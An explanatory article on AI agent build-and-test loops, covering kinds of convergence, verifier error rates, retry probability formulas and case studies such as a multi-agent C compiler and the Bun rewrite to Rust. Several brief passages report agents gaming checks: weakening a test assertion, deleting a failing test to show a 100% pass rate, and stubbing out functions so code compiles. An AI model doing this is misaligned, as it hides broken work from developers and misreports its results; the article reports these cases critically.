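# When AI agents' build-and-test loops converge: objective checks and human judgement

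## What the loop is and what it means for it to converge

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions with tools, such as editing files and running programs, over many steps. Software developers now often run agents in a loop. The agent builds something, a check examines it, the agent revises it based on the result, and the round repeats. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), a guide from the company behind the Claude models, defines loops as agents "repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met". The verifier is whatever accepts, rejects or scores the work in each round. Engineers say that a loop converges when it arrives at a result, but they use the word for quite different results. A small example shows the differences.

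### A date parser in three rounds

Suppose a British office wants a program that converts the dates its staff type into the standard year-month-day form. Staff write the day first, so 03/04/2026 means 3 April. A developer writes ten tests, each with an input and the answer the program should give, and tells an agent to keep working until all ten pass.

In round one, the agent sees the request and the tests. It writes a parser that handles the standard form and full month names, reads dates with slashes in the American order, month first, and rejects any month above 12 or day above 31. Seven tests pass and three fail, and the output shows the expected and actual answers for each failure. "5 Mar 2026" fails because the parser doesn't handle short month names. 25/12/2026 fails because the parser takes 25 as the month and rejects it. 29 February 2025 fails because the parser returns a date that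 does not exist.

In round two, the agent receives its own file and those three messages. It adds the short names, a leap-year rule for February, and a rule that swaps the two numbers when the first exceeds 12. These changes fix all three failures but cause a new one. The first version rejected 31/04/2026 only because it read 31 as the month. The new version swaps the numbers and returns 31 April, which does not exist. A change that breaks something that worked before is called a regression. The test run now has nine passes and one failure.

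In round three, the agent replaces its own day-counting code with the programming language's calendar library, which rejects dates that don't exist. Ten tests pass, and the loop stops.

| Input | Answer wanted | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-03-05 | 2026-03-05 | pass | pass | pass |
| 5 March 2026 | 2026-03-05 | pass | pass | pass |
| March 5, 2026 | 2026-03-05 | pass | pass | pass |
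| 5 Mar 2026 | 2026-03-05 | fail | pass | pass |
| 25/12/2026 | 2026-12-25 | fail | pass | pass |
| 05/05/2026 | 2026-05-05 | pass | pass | pass |
| 29 February 2024 | 2024-02-29 | pass | pass | pass |
| 29 February 2025 | error | fail | pass | pass |
| 31/04/2026 | error | pass | fail | pass |
| hello | error | pass | pass | pass |

The ten tests form an objective verifier, a check whose result comes from running or proving something rather than from anyone's opinion. A proof checker is another. So is a comparison with an oracle, an existing program or record that gives the right answer for any input tried. The office may have an old parser that it trusts, and an agent writing a new C compiler can use an established one as its oracle. A manager who glanced at the new parser's output and pronounced it fine would be an approximate judge, meaning a person, or a model standing in for one, whose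 judgement reflects quality imperfectly. The same check can also serve as a reward in training, where developers adjust the model to make accepted behaviour more likely. In the loops described here, the model stays fixed and only the work changes.

### Three things called convergence

The work may simply stop changing. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a loop as one rule applied repeatedly, a<sub>t+1</sub> = F(a<sub>t</sub>), with each output a<sub>t</sub> becoming the next input. On the same model, repeated paraphrasing brought successive outputs closer in meaning, while repeated negation kept their meaning shifting. Loops can also cycle through the same outputs, which *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) lists among the findings of earlier work. All of this can happen without a verifier. The date parser could stop changing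 with nine of its ten tests passing if the agent kept concluding that the last test was mistaken and returned the same file. It could cycle if two tests contradicted each other, since each repair would undo the one before.

Convergence on the check, the kind engineering papers usually count, means that the loop reaches a result the verifier accepts. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), for instance, covers loops that turn plain-language descriptions into SysML v2, a formal language for describing engineered systems. It counts a case as converged when a conformance checker finds zero errors, and 309 of 604 cases met that standard on the first attempt. A well-formed description of the wrong system could also meet it. The work may also keep changing after the verifier accepts it, because without an exit the agent could rearrange the date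 parser indefinitely, with all ten tests passing every time.

Convergence on the task means that the result does what was wanted. The date parser from round three hasn't reached that point, because it still reads the month first unless the first number exceeds 12. It silently misreads 132 dates every year, including 03/04/2026, which it reads as 4 March. The tests in the table don't catch this because none has two different numbers that could both be months.

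A correct program can also fail the check. If the developer had mistyped the expected answer for "5 Mar 2026" as 2026-05-03, a parser that did everything the office wanted would fail, and an agent that kept going would have to break the parser to pass.

To see whether an agent that passes the check has also done the task, an evaluator can divide the tests into visible tests, which the agent can run while it works, and held-out tests, which are used only to grade the result. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has visible tests that exercise each feature of a program alone and held-out tests that combine the features as a real user would. It uses the difference in pass rates to measure how far an agent worked to the tests instead of the specification. The difference alone does not show whether the agent gamed the tests or misunderstood the task. A single held-out test on 03/04/2026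 would have caught the date parser's error, although its agent had not gamed the tests.

An agent that can edit the verifier can get its work accepted without fixing it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the basic loop in about a dozen lines of code: run the tests, stop if they pass, otherwise give the model the errors and apply its fix, and repeat until the attempts run out. It calls the test runner an "incorruptible critic". The runner may be incorruptible, but the tests are files, which an agent with write access can change. Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, studied agents that wrote and repaired the tests of a large web application, and counted a family of test scenarios as converged when all its tests passed within the retry limit. Seven of ten families converged. In one repair, the agent had replaced a check that a value equals 5 with a check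 that passes for any non-zero value. In another suite, it deleted the test that kept failing, and the final report showed a 100% pass rate. Lee's 70% convergence rate therefore doesn't show that the tests in all seven families worked.

Builders can use a stricter check. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) requires safety-critical Java code to pass all twelve phases of a verification pipeline, plus an audit for vacuous proofs, which succeed without establishing anything. All 15 runs met this standard. It is much stronger than passing ten hand-written tests, but a proof shows only that the program meets its specification, so somebody still has to specify the right thing.

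### The rates that govern a loop

How often these outcomes differ depends on a few rates, which probability models of such loops take as inputs. The success rate per attempt, p, is the probability that one attempt, or one stage of it, is right. The false acceptance rate, ρ0, is the share of wrong work that the verifier passes, and the false rejection rate, ρ1, is the share of right work that it fails. The repair rate, α, is how often a revision makes wrong work right, and the damage rate, β, is how often a revision makes right work wrong.

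Suppose 100 agents each write a date parser once and 80 of the parsers are right, so p = 0.8. The tests accept all 80, so ρ1 = 0, but they also accept 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so ρ0 = 10/20, or 50%. Of the 90 accepted parsers, 10 are wrong, or about 11%. That figure depends on the quality of both the agents and the tests, so a reader who mistakes it for ρ0 will greatly overestimate the tests.

### From self-criticism to goal commands

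In some early loops, the model that did the work also judged it. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote an answer, criticised it and revised it for at most four rounds, stopping at a fixed count or when its own feedback indicated that it should. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks, from dialogue to code. The exception was mathematics, where GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on its own mathematics was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source indicated that an answer was wrong, the gain rose above five points, so the models could often fix errors they had failed to notice.

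In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a separate evaluator decides whether to accept the model's work. After each failure, the model writes itself a short note on what went wrong and tries again, until the evaluator accepts. For programming tasks, the evaluator ran up to six tests that the model had written beforehand. Accuracy rose from GPT-4's 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but fell from 80% to 77% on MBPP, a similar set. Shinn and colleagues attributed the difference to the tests. Of the programs that passed the self-written tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. These are shares of accepted programs, so they are not ρ0.

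They also ran the loop without tests on 50 hard Rust problems, and accuracy dropped to 52%, against 60% for a single attempt, a difference of only four problems. The agent could not tell when it had finished and went on to make harmful edits. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) reports similar damage. In one experiment, the share of valid answers rose to 0.87 after two repairs and fell to 0.12 by the sixth, after the experimenters had introduced a mismatched prompt.

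The version that caught on among programmers had no stopping rule at all. Geoffrey Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, a post from July 2025, described a technique that he named after a character in *The Simpsons* and that fits on one line:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

The line feeds a file of instructions to a coding agent and, whenever the agent finishes, feeds it the same file again. Each pass starts with an empty memory, so the plan and the specifications live in files, and the agent takes one item per pass. Huntley relies on tests, type checkers and anything else that can reject bad code, and calls these checks back pressure. When he used the loop to build a programming language, the agent tended to write placeholder code, and he noticed only after a month that his specification defined one keyword twice, for opposing purposes. Dex (2026), in *A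 Brief History of Ralph*, reports that Huntley calls running the loop too long "overbaking". The agent then starts adding features nobody asked for, such as post-quantum cryptography.

In 2026, makers of coding tools built the loop into their products. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, noted on 30 April that OpenAI's coding agent had gained its own version of Ralph. PHP Architect's *Introduction to Loop Engineering* (2026) dates the /goal command in Anthropic's Claude Code to May.

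The two differ in who decides that the work is finished. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, the working model can mark a goal complete once it has compared the goal with concrete evidence such as test output; running out of budget does not count as completion. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, a second, smaller model reads the conversation after each turn and judges the condition met, not yet met, or impossible. The second model runs no commands and opens no files, so even when the condition is an objective check, such as all tests passing, the final verdict is an approximate judgement based on a transcript. Addy Osmani, a director at Google Cloud, thinks separating the maker from the checker is the most useful structural feature of a loop, but he still calls "done" a claim rather than a proof.

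### What a loop needs

In *Knowing When to Stop*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Yoko Li (2026) names four requirements for convergence: a stated target, a way to inspect the current state, edits precise enough to leave the rest intact, and a stopping rule from outside the generator. The list is a practitioner's summary, drawn from conversations with engineers and researchers. Nobody has tested it as a whole, though several of the results above are relevant to parts of it.

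"Make it better" is not a target in Li's sense, and even a detailed target can be wrong. Dex once had one agent write specifications from half a page of notes and a second agent build from them. He read neither the specifications nor the code. The product was poor, and the specifications turned out to be far from what he wanted. The British office's order of day and month is a small example of the same omission.

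Inspection matters because a bare "fail" gives the agent little to work with. Madaan and colleagues compared specific criticism with generic criticism and with none. When ChatGPT was asked to reverse the sentiment of a text, it scored 43.2 with specific criticism, 31.2 with generic criticism and 0 with none. In a task of making code faster, the corresponding scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, so how much specific criticism helps depends heavily on the task.

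Li contrasts code, where an agent can change one function, with open-ended image generation, where another round often means a whole new picture. Small edits lower the risk of damage but don't remove it, as the swap rule in round two of the date parser showed.

The stopping rule also has to cover unreachable goals. Li added an artificial delay that capped a web page's quality score at about 89, then asked Claude Code to raise the score to 100. The score rose from 26 to 89 over the first $1.40 of computing and did not improve over the next $2.84. The evaluating model sent the agent back to work 14 times, even though the agent had correctly reported around the fifth try that the goal was impossible.

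## Why repeated attempts succeed when the verifier is reliable

Li's web page could not score 100, so retrying was useless. But if the success rate per attempt, p, is above zero and the verifier never errs, enough attempts will almost certainly produce a right result, even if p is small.

### The formula for a single task

An attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds for the next, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The probability of at least one success within n attempts is therefore

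1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

Let E be the average number of attempts the agent needs when each attempt succeeds with probability p. The agent always makes one attempt. With probability 1 − p, that attempt fails and the agent is back where it started, needing E more attempts on average. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

An agent that writes a correct date parser 30% of the time needs 3.3 attempts on average and has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If it succeeds only 1% of the time, it needs 100 attempts on average. A developer who allowed exactly 100 would still have a 37% chance of getting no correct parser, and would need to allow 299 for a 95% chance of getting one.

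The agent has to produce a correct solution only once, because the loop stops when the verifier accepts it. Acceptance is what probability theory calls an absorbing state, one that the process never leaves. If the agent kept revising a correct solution instead, it would risk breaking it in every round. Stopping also makes any wrong acceptance permanent, so the argument requires a verifier that never accepts incorrect work.

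*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of run in which a model could submit up to 999 answers. In one, the model learned whether each answer was right, and the run ended at the first fully correct one. In the other, the model learned only that its answer had been saved, and the run continued until the budget ran out or a second model judged three submissions in a row to be equivalent. Resubmission raised scores on all the benchmarks. Feedback on correctness mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software tasks. The experimenters had removed the exam's multiple-choice questions, which a model with such feedback could have answered by elimination.

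Succeeding once in several attempts is much easier than succeeding every time, and the two measures can rank models differently. *Bank-World* (2026) gave agents 25 banking tasks and eight attempts at each. In one setting, a Gemini model fully solved 19 tasks at least once but none of them all eight times, while an Opus model solved only 17 at least once but six of those every time. A bank with a reliable verifier and time for eight attempts would get more tasks done with Gemini, but if it had to trust every result unchecked, Opus's consistency on those six tasks would matter more.

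### Four stages in a row

Much software has to pass several checks in order. Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, model an agent that produces formally verified programs in four stages. It generates code, gets it to compile, finds loop invariants (statements that stay true on every pass through a loop), and has an automatic solver prove that the program meets its specification. At each step, the work advances to the next stage with probability δ or stays where it is with probability 1 − δ. The final, verified state is absorbing, which means the work never leaves it.

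Each stage is a small version of the single-task problem, so it takes 1/δ steps on average, and four stages take 4/δ. At δ = 0.3 that is 13.3 steps. The average is a poor guide to a time limit, though. Work is unfinished after k steps exactly when those steps contain three successes or fewer, so the probability of needing more than k steps is

Σ<sub>i=0..3</sub> C(k, i) δ<sup>i</sup>(1 − δ)<sup>k−i</sup>

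where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i steps out of k. At δ = 0.3 this gives:

| Step limit | Probability that the work is still unfinished |
|---|---|
| 13 | 42% |
| 20 | 11% |
| 30 | 0.9% |

The model converges quickly mostly because the agent keeps the stages it has finished. If every failure sent the agent back to the first stage, it would need four successes in a row, which takes about 175 steps on average at δ = 0.3. The model has no backward moves, but in practice running a real solver may well show that the code is wrong, and the agent then has to return to stage one. The stages can also have different success rates. The average is then the sum of 1/δ over the stages, so three stages at 0.8 and one at 0.1 take 13.75 steps, ten of them in the weak stage. If δ is set to the weakest stage's rate, 4/δ is an upper bound on the average.

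To test the result, Dantas and colleagues ran 90,000 trials, 10,000 for each of nine values of δ from 0.1 to 0.9. Each trial added up four random numbers drawn from the distribution their mathematical model assumes. At δ = 0.3 the simulated average was 13.316, against a theoretical 13.333. This confirms the algebra, but no language model took part, so the trials don't show whether real models behave as assumed. In the abstract, they claim that the trials confirm the bound "accurately mirrors system behavior", though in the limitations section they leave tests with real models to future work. They also list success rates between 0.36 and 0.88 from earlier studies, but these are mostly single-attempt rates for different systems on different tasks, so they don't show that a rate stays constant over retries.

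The paper also contains two errors that matter to anyone using it to set budgets. One passage gives the average as 4/δ − 3, which contradicts the theorem. At δ = 1, that formula gives one step, although the work must still pass through four stages. The paper's bound on the probability of long runs is also too low, because it omits a factor that grows with the number of steps. At δ = 0.3, the bound for runs of more than 30 steps is about 0.03%, but the true probability is 0.9%. The higher figure is consistent with the paper's own simulation, in which one run in a hundred took about 30 steps or more.

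### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Both results use one success rate, but a developer usually gives an agent many tasks, some much harder than others. Putting the average rate into the formula then makes the answers far too optimistic.

Suppose that p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.5 for half the tasks and 0.01 for the other half. Ten attempts would solve nearly all the easy tasks and about 10% of the hard ones, or 55% overall. Applying the average p of 0.255 to every task would wrongly predict 95%.

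| Attempts per task | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | All tasks solved | Prediction from the average p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 1.0% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 2.0% | 38.5% | 44.5% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 4.9% | 50.9% | 77.1% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.6% | 54.7% | 94.7% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.4% | 81.7% | 100.0% |

Easy tasks take two attempts on average and hard tasks take 100, so the average for an equal mix is 51. Calculating it from the average success probability per attempt, p, would give about four.

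A failed attempt is also evidence that the task is hard. Among tasks still unsolved after ten attempts, 99.9% are hard. As the share of hard tasks grows, the success rate on unsolved tasks falls with every round, from 25.5% on the first attempt to 17.4%, 11.0%, 6.6% and 4.0% on the next four. Each task's own success rate stays the same, but someone watching those figures could easily conclude that the agent was getting worse.

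Real tasks vary in difficulty, and after many attempts the hardest ones account for most of the remaining failures. If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, the average failure rate after n attempts is 1/(n + 1). Reducing it to 0.1% takes 999 attempts, whereas ten are enough if every task has p = 0.5. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data from Pythia, a family of small language models, on 128 mathematics problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula (1 − p)^n predicts, but the average over all the problems fell only as a power of that number. They also proved that such a power law appears when enough tasks have success rates close to zero and, under mild conditions, only then.

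The average number of attempts can be infinite even when every task has p above zero. This happens when p is evenly spread, because a few nearly impossible tasks need so many attempts that they make the average infinite. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) show in *More Bang for the Buck* that it happens whenever the average failure rate after n attempts falls like n<sup>−α</sup> with α below 1. They measured α = 0.34 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HumanEval. At that rate, halving the share of unsolved problems takes nearly eight times as many attempts.

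One remedy is to attempt every task once, set aside the solved ones, and repeat with the rest. When nobody knows in advance which tasks are hard, provably no other way of distributing independent attempts solves more tasks for the same budget. In the half-and-half example, an agent that stuck with each task until it was solved would finish about two tasks per hundred attempts in the long run, while one attempt at each of a hundred tasks would solve 25 or 26. On grade-school mathematics problems, the same Llama model solved 81% in one round, but only 34% with the same number of attempts when it stayed with each problem. For a developer with only one task, the result is useful only as a reason to limit the number of attempts.

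### Measurements from 2024 to 2026

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reported early large-scale measurements of repeated attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and requests from GitHub, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of issues in one attempt and 56% in at least one of 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Each attempt was a complete, independent agent run and counted as a success if it passed the project's own tests.

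Making more attempts can add little without a reliable way to pick out the right answer. In one experiment on competition mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced at least one right answer for 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts and for 98.4% in 10,000. But when the experimenters chose answers by majority vote, or with a model trained to score them, the share of problems answered correctly rose at most from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

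Stronger models show the same flattening. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 difficult mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. One run solved 29% and all 32 together solved 46%. Doubling the number of runs from one to two added 5.4 percentage points, and doubling it from 16 to 32 added 1.5.

Two runs can reveal that problems are unequally difficult. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, with different tools around the model, on 48 of the benchmark's hardest problems. Each run solved six problems and together they solved eight, so both solved the same four. If all 48 had been equally hard, the expected overlap would have been less than one. Repeated attempts can still match a stronger system's score. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that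 GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on those problems, and that GPT-5.4 at a high effort setting also solved 38% at least once in ten runs.

*CUA-SWE* (2026) tests agents on visual software, including games. GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 game tasks on its first attempt, 17 within two attempts and 18 within three. It solved ten of those 18 on all three attempts. If every task had the same 38% chance of success, it would have solved only one or two all three times.

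Repeated attempts add less when each attempt is more likely to succeed. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna made four attempts at a formal proof for each of 31 tasks. The checker accepted 107 of the 124 attempts, including at least one for every task. On a renamed variant of the tasks, it accepted 90 attempts, which covered 29 tasks. Guidance drawn from earlier failures raised the number of accepted attempts on the variant from 90 to 109 but the number of solved tasks only from 29 to 30, so with four attempts available, it mostly reduced how many attempts were needed.

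The table compares some of these measurements with what the formula gives if every task has the same success rate.

| Measurement | Attempts | Success rate per attempt | Prediction with equal difficulty | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, SWE-bench Lite | 250 | 15.9% | over 99.9% | 56% |
| Epoch AI, GPT-5 on FrontierMath | 32 | 29% | over 99.9% | 46% |
| *CUA-SWE*, GPT-6 Astra on games | 3 | 37.9% | 76% | 62.1% |
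| *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, renamed tasks | 4 | 72.6% | 99.4% | 93.5% |

The shortfall is largest where the model made many attempts and could hardly ever solve some of the tasks. It is consistent with the formula for a single task, which Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed problem by problem.

### When one attempt affects the next

In most of these experiments, each attempt started from scratch. In a build-and-test loop, the agent usually sees its previous work and the reason it failed, so attempts aren't independent and p can rise or fall.

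The chance of success can rise from one attempt to the next. *CIPHER* (2026) describes a data analysis agent that responds to code that won't run by sending it to an analysis step and then to an editor. On one benchmark, 59.7% of steps ran on the first try and at least 99% ran by the second retry. Three independent tries, each with a 59.7% chance of success, would get 93.5% of steps to run, or fewer if some steps were harder than others. So the retries must have had better odds than the first tries, presumably because the agent could use what it had learned from the failure. The check tested only whether the code ran, which is much easier to achieve than a correct analysis.

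The chance that another attempt succeeds can also fall towards zero if the agent stops changing its code. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) had coding agents verify their own work repeatedly on 500 GitHub issues, and 78–85% of these passes left the code exactly as it was. Resubmitting the same program gets the same verdict, however reliable the verifier is. Varying the instructions made the attempts differ, and the agents solved 305 of the issues with at least one of eight different prompts.

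In *The Debugging Decay Index*, Adnan and Kuhn (2025) asked when an agent should abandon a conversation and start again. They tested 18 models on HumanEval and found that most lost 60–80% of their debugging effectiveness within two or three attempts. This is weak evidence that long conversations harm the model, because a steep decline can occur even when success rates stay constant, as in the half-and-half example. Their comparison with a fixed budget of six attempts is better evidence. Clearing the conversation partway through raised a Llama model's score from 72.6% to 82.3% and a DeepSeek model's from 84.1% to 92.1%. All nine models in the comparison gained from the later of two restart points, though some gained less than a percentage point, and two did slightly worse with the earlier one. These were mostly small models on short problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved everything within about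 two attempts, so there was no decline to measure.

Restarting an agent discards its progress along with its mistakes, and on long tasks there is more progress to lose. McFadyen and colleagues compared using a fixed budget for one long run with splitting it across several shorter ones. Splitting helped most on question-and-answer benchmarks and least where the agent worked with files and programs that kept their state, as is usual in software development. A developer might therefore restart an agent that keeps making the same edit, but leave one running while its test results are still improving.

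### When p is zero, or nearly

The formula implies that repeated attempts will eventually succeed if p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is above zero, but p may be zero. Brown and colleagues found that no Pythia model solved any problem in a set taken from programming contests, even with 10,000 attempts per problem.

Experiments can't settle whether such a rate is zero or merely small. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 100 more attempts at each of ten of the problems it had failed 32 times, and it solved none. For any one problem, 100 failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence. Epoch AI gives a rough example of a lower rate that such a test would probably miss. If a problem needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the problem about once in 1,024 attempts. It would then need about 709 attempts for an even chance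 of success, so for most budgets the rate is effectively zero.

Giving a system new tools can help more than giving it more attempts. ChatGPT Agent was the only system in Epoch AI's collection that could search the web, and it solved 14 problems that no other system had solved in any run. GPT-5 solved only one such problem in 32 runs.

A better verifier doesn't by itself raise p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 math problems that were still open in August 2026, with statements written in Lean, a language whose proof checker can test every step. An agent has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget. The checker can reject wrong proofs, but the loop succeeds only if the agent writes a correct one.

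### Keeping the best version

Many loops use a score, such as the number of tests passed, with no set threshold for acceptable work. A common rule is to save the best version so far and replace it only when a new one scores higher. The saved score after n rounds is then the highest of the first n scores. It never falls, because adding a number to a list can't lower the list's maximum.

The loop never replaces a saved version with one that passes fewer tests, so once it reaches nine passing tests, it never goes back to eight. But it can stay at nine forever. For example, the only way to pass the tenth test might be to rewrite the program, and the half-finished rewrite might pass only six tests. An agent that must continue from the saved version then loses the rewrite every time.

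The guarantee also applies only to what the score measures. Suppose an agent working on the British office's date parser first writes a version that reads the day first, as the staff do, but doesn't recognise short month names. It passes nine of the ten tests and returns an error for "5 Mar 2026", so the typist knows that something is wrong. The agent then produces the round-three parser, which passes all ten tests but reads the month first. The rule saves the new parser and discards the old one, so the score rises from nine to ten while the program gets worse for the office.

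## Software that agents have built against an objective check

The British office's date parser had ten tests, and an incorrect program could pass them all. In 2026, agents built far larger programs against thousands of tests, most of them based on software that already worked. In his February 2026 post *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini explains in detail how he used such tests to keep agents on track.

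Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used 16 agents running the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model to write a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The agents wrote it from scratch in another language, Rust, without internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor, although it needs GCC, an established compiler, for part of the job.

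### How the tests divided and guided the work

Each agent ran in a loop like Huntley's, and no agent was in charge of the others. An agent claimed a task by putting a small text file in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system forced the second to pick another. When an agent finished its task, it merged its work with the other agents' changes and deleted the file.

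This worked because the test suites contained hundreds of independent tests, so each of the 16 agents could work on a different failure. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, Carlini had each agent work on compiling a different open-source program, such as the SQLite database or the Lua programming language.

Carlini writes that most of his effort went into the agents' tests, feedback and surroundings. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so his test program printed a few lines at most and saved the details to a file. Each error in the file had the word ERROR and the reason on the same line, which let an agent find it with a text search. The agents also had no sense of time and would run tests for hours, so Carlini added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests.

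Each agent used the same sample of tests in every run, but different agents had different samples. With a fixed sample, an agent can tell when it has broken something, because a test that used to pass now fails. If the sample changed every time, a lower score might only mean that the new tests were harder.

If a bad change breaks only one test, a 10% sample of the suite has a 10% chance of including that test, though the chance of including at least one broken test rises to 88% if the change breaks 20. Sixteen independent samples of that size would together cover about 81% of the suite, so the agents would still need full runs.

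Near the end of the project, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini responded by adding continuous integration, which automatically tests each change when an agent submits it, and stricter rules against changes that broke working code. The second version of the date parser would have failed such a rule because it introduced a regression, even though it passed more tests than the first.

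Carlini thinks the verifier must be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". He left the coding to the agents, but kept watching for mistakes that the tests missed and wrote new tests to catch them.

### One giant test

Progress stalled when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. Building the kernel is effectively a single test that passes only if the compiler handles every file correctly. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes, so running 16 agents was no better than running one.

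Carlini's solution was to use GCC as an oracle. He wrote a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its share correctly. If it failed, the test program could recompile some of that share with GCC and try again to narrow down the fault.

Some made-up numbers show why this helped. Suppose the kernel has 1,600 files and the agents' compiler miscompiles 16 of them. If it compiles the whole kernel, the test fails until the agents have fixed all 16 faults. If it compiles a random 100 files and GCC compiles the other 1,500, there is about a 64% chance that the 100 include at least one miscompiled file. If they include exactly one, an agent can find it by repeatedly halving the group, which takes at most seven more builds. Another agent starts with a different 100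 files and will probably find a different fault. Each repair also produces a visible result, because a group of files that failed now works.

Halving works only if a single file can cause the failure. Carlini found pairs of files that failed together but worked separately. If the two files land in different halves, both halves pass, so halving can't locate the fault. To find such pairs, he used delta debugging, which keeps removing files from a failing group as long as the remaining files still fail. The agents' compiler could eventually handle every file.

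### Where the compiler levelled off

Carlini tried hard to fix the compiler's remaining weaknesses, with limited success. New features and bug fixes still frequently broke working code, despite the automatic tests.

The programs the compiler produces are also slow. Even with all its optimisations on, its output is less efficient than GCC's with all optimisations off. Tests that check only for the right answer do not catch this. Carlini had assigned one agent specifically to make the output efficient, though, so the problem was not simply neglected.

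On x86 processors, Linux starts up in an old 16-bit mode and needs a small piece of code written for it. The agents' compiler could produce correct code for this mode, but the result took up more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32, so the compiler calls GCC for this step. The agents' assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. The compiler also fails to build some other projects. Carlini calls its code reasonable but far below an expert's standard. Outsiders have since tested the compiler, and the compiler engineer Chris Lattner has reviewed its code.

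Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same project. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. He believes the latest compiler is close to the limit of what Opus 4.6 can do. If he is right, more rounds with the same model would achieve little.

### Moving Bun to another language

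*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using agents to translate an existing program into another language without changing what it did, whereas the C compiler was a new program that had to behave like an old one. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and includes tools for installing, packaging and testing them. Jarred Sumner had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Many of Bun's crashes and leaks came from memory that the program released too early, twice or never. Rust's compiler rejects many of these errors before the program can run.

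Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Both detailed success stories therefore come from employees of the company that makes the model.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. On one version of Linux, its test suite ran 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million checks. The tests were in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. Willison considers this crucial to the rewrite.

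To prepare, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and had agents determine when the program should release each piece of memory. He then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. The agents usually worked in groups of four. One wrote a change, two looked for reasons it was wrong, and the fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers did not see the first agent's reasoning. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once.

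At first, none of the new code worked. The first objective check was Rust's compiler, which reported about 16,000 errors. Sumner's loop sorted them by module and file and divided them among the agents. Some agents then got modules to compile by replacing the difficult functions with stubs, placeholders that left the program unable to work. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

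The agents moved on to the tests once the program could start. The first full run on Bun's test servers had failures in 972 test files. Two days later, 23 files still had failures, and after another day and a half, the Linux version passed every test. Windows took longer, and versions that had passed often failed again in later runs. On 14 May, 11 days after the work began, all six versions passed. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the new code. He reports that nobody had deleted or skipped a test.

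Throughout the 11 days, Sumner checked the agents' output for problems and had Claude change the loop's instructions when something went wrong. He also compared much of the Rust code with the original himself. He estimates that the same work would have taken three engineers about a year. The agents' computing cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

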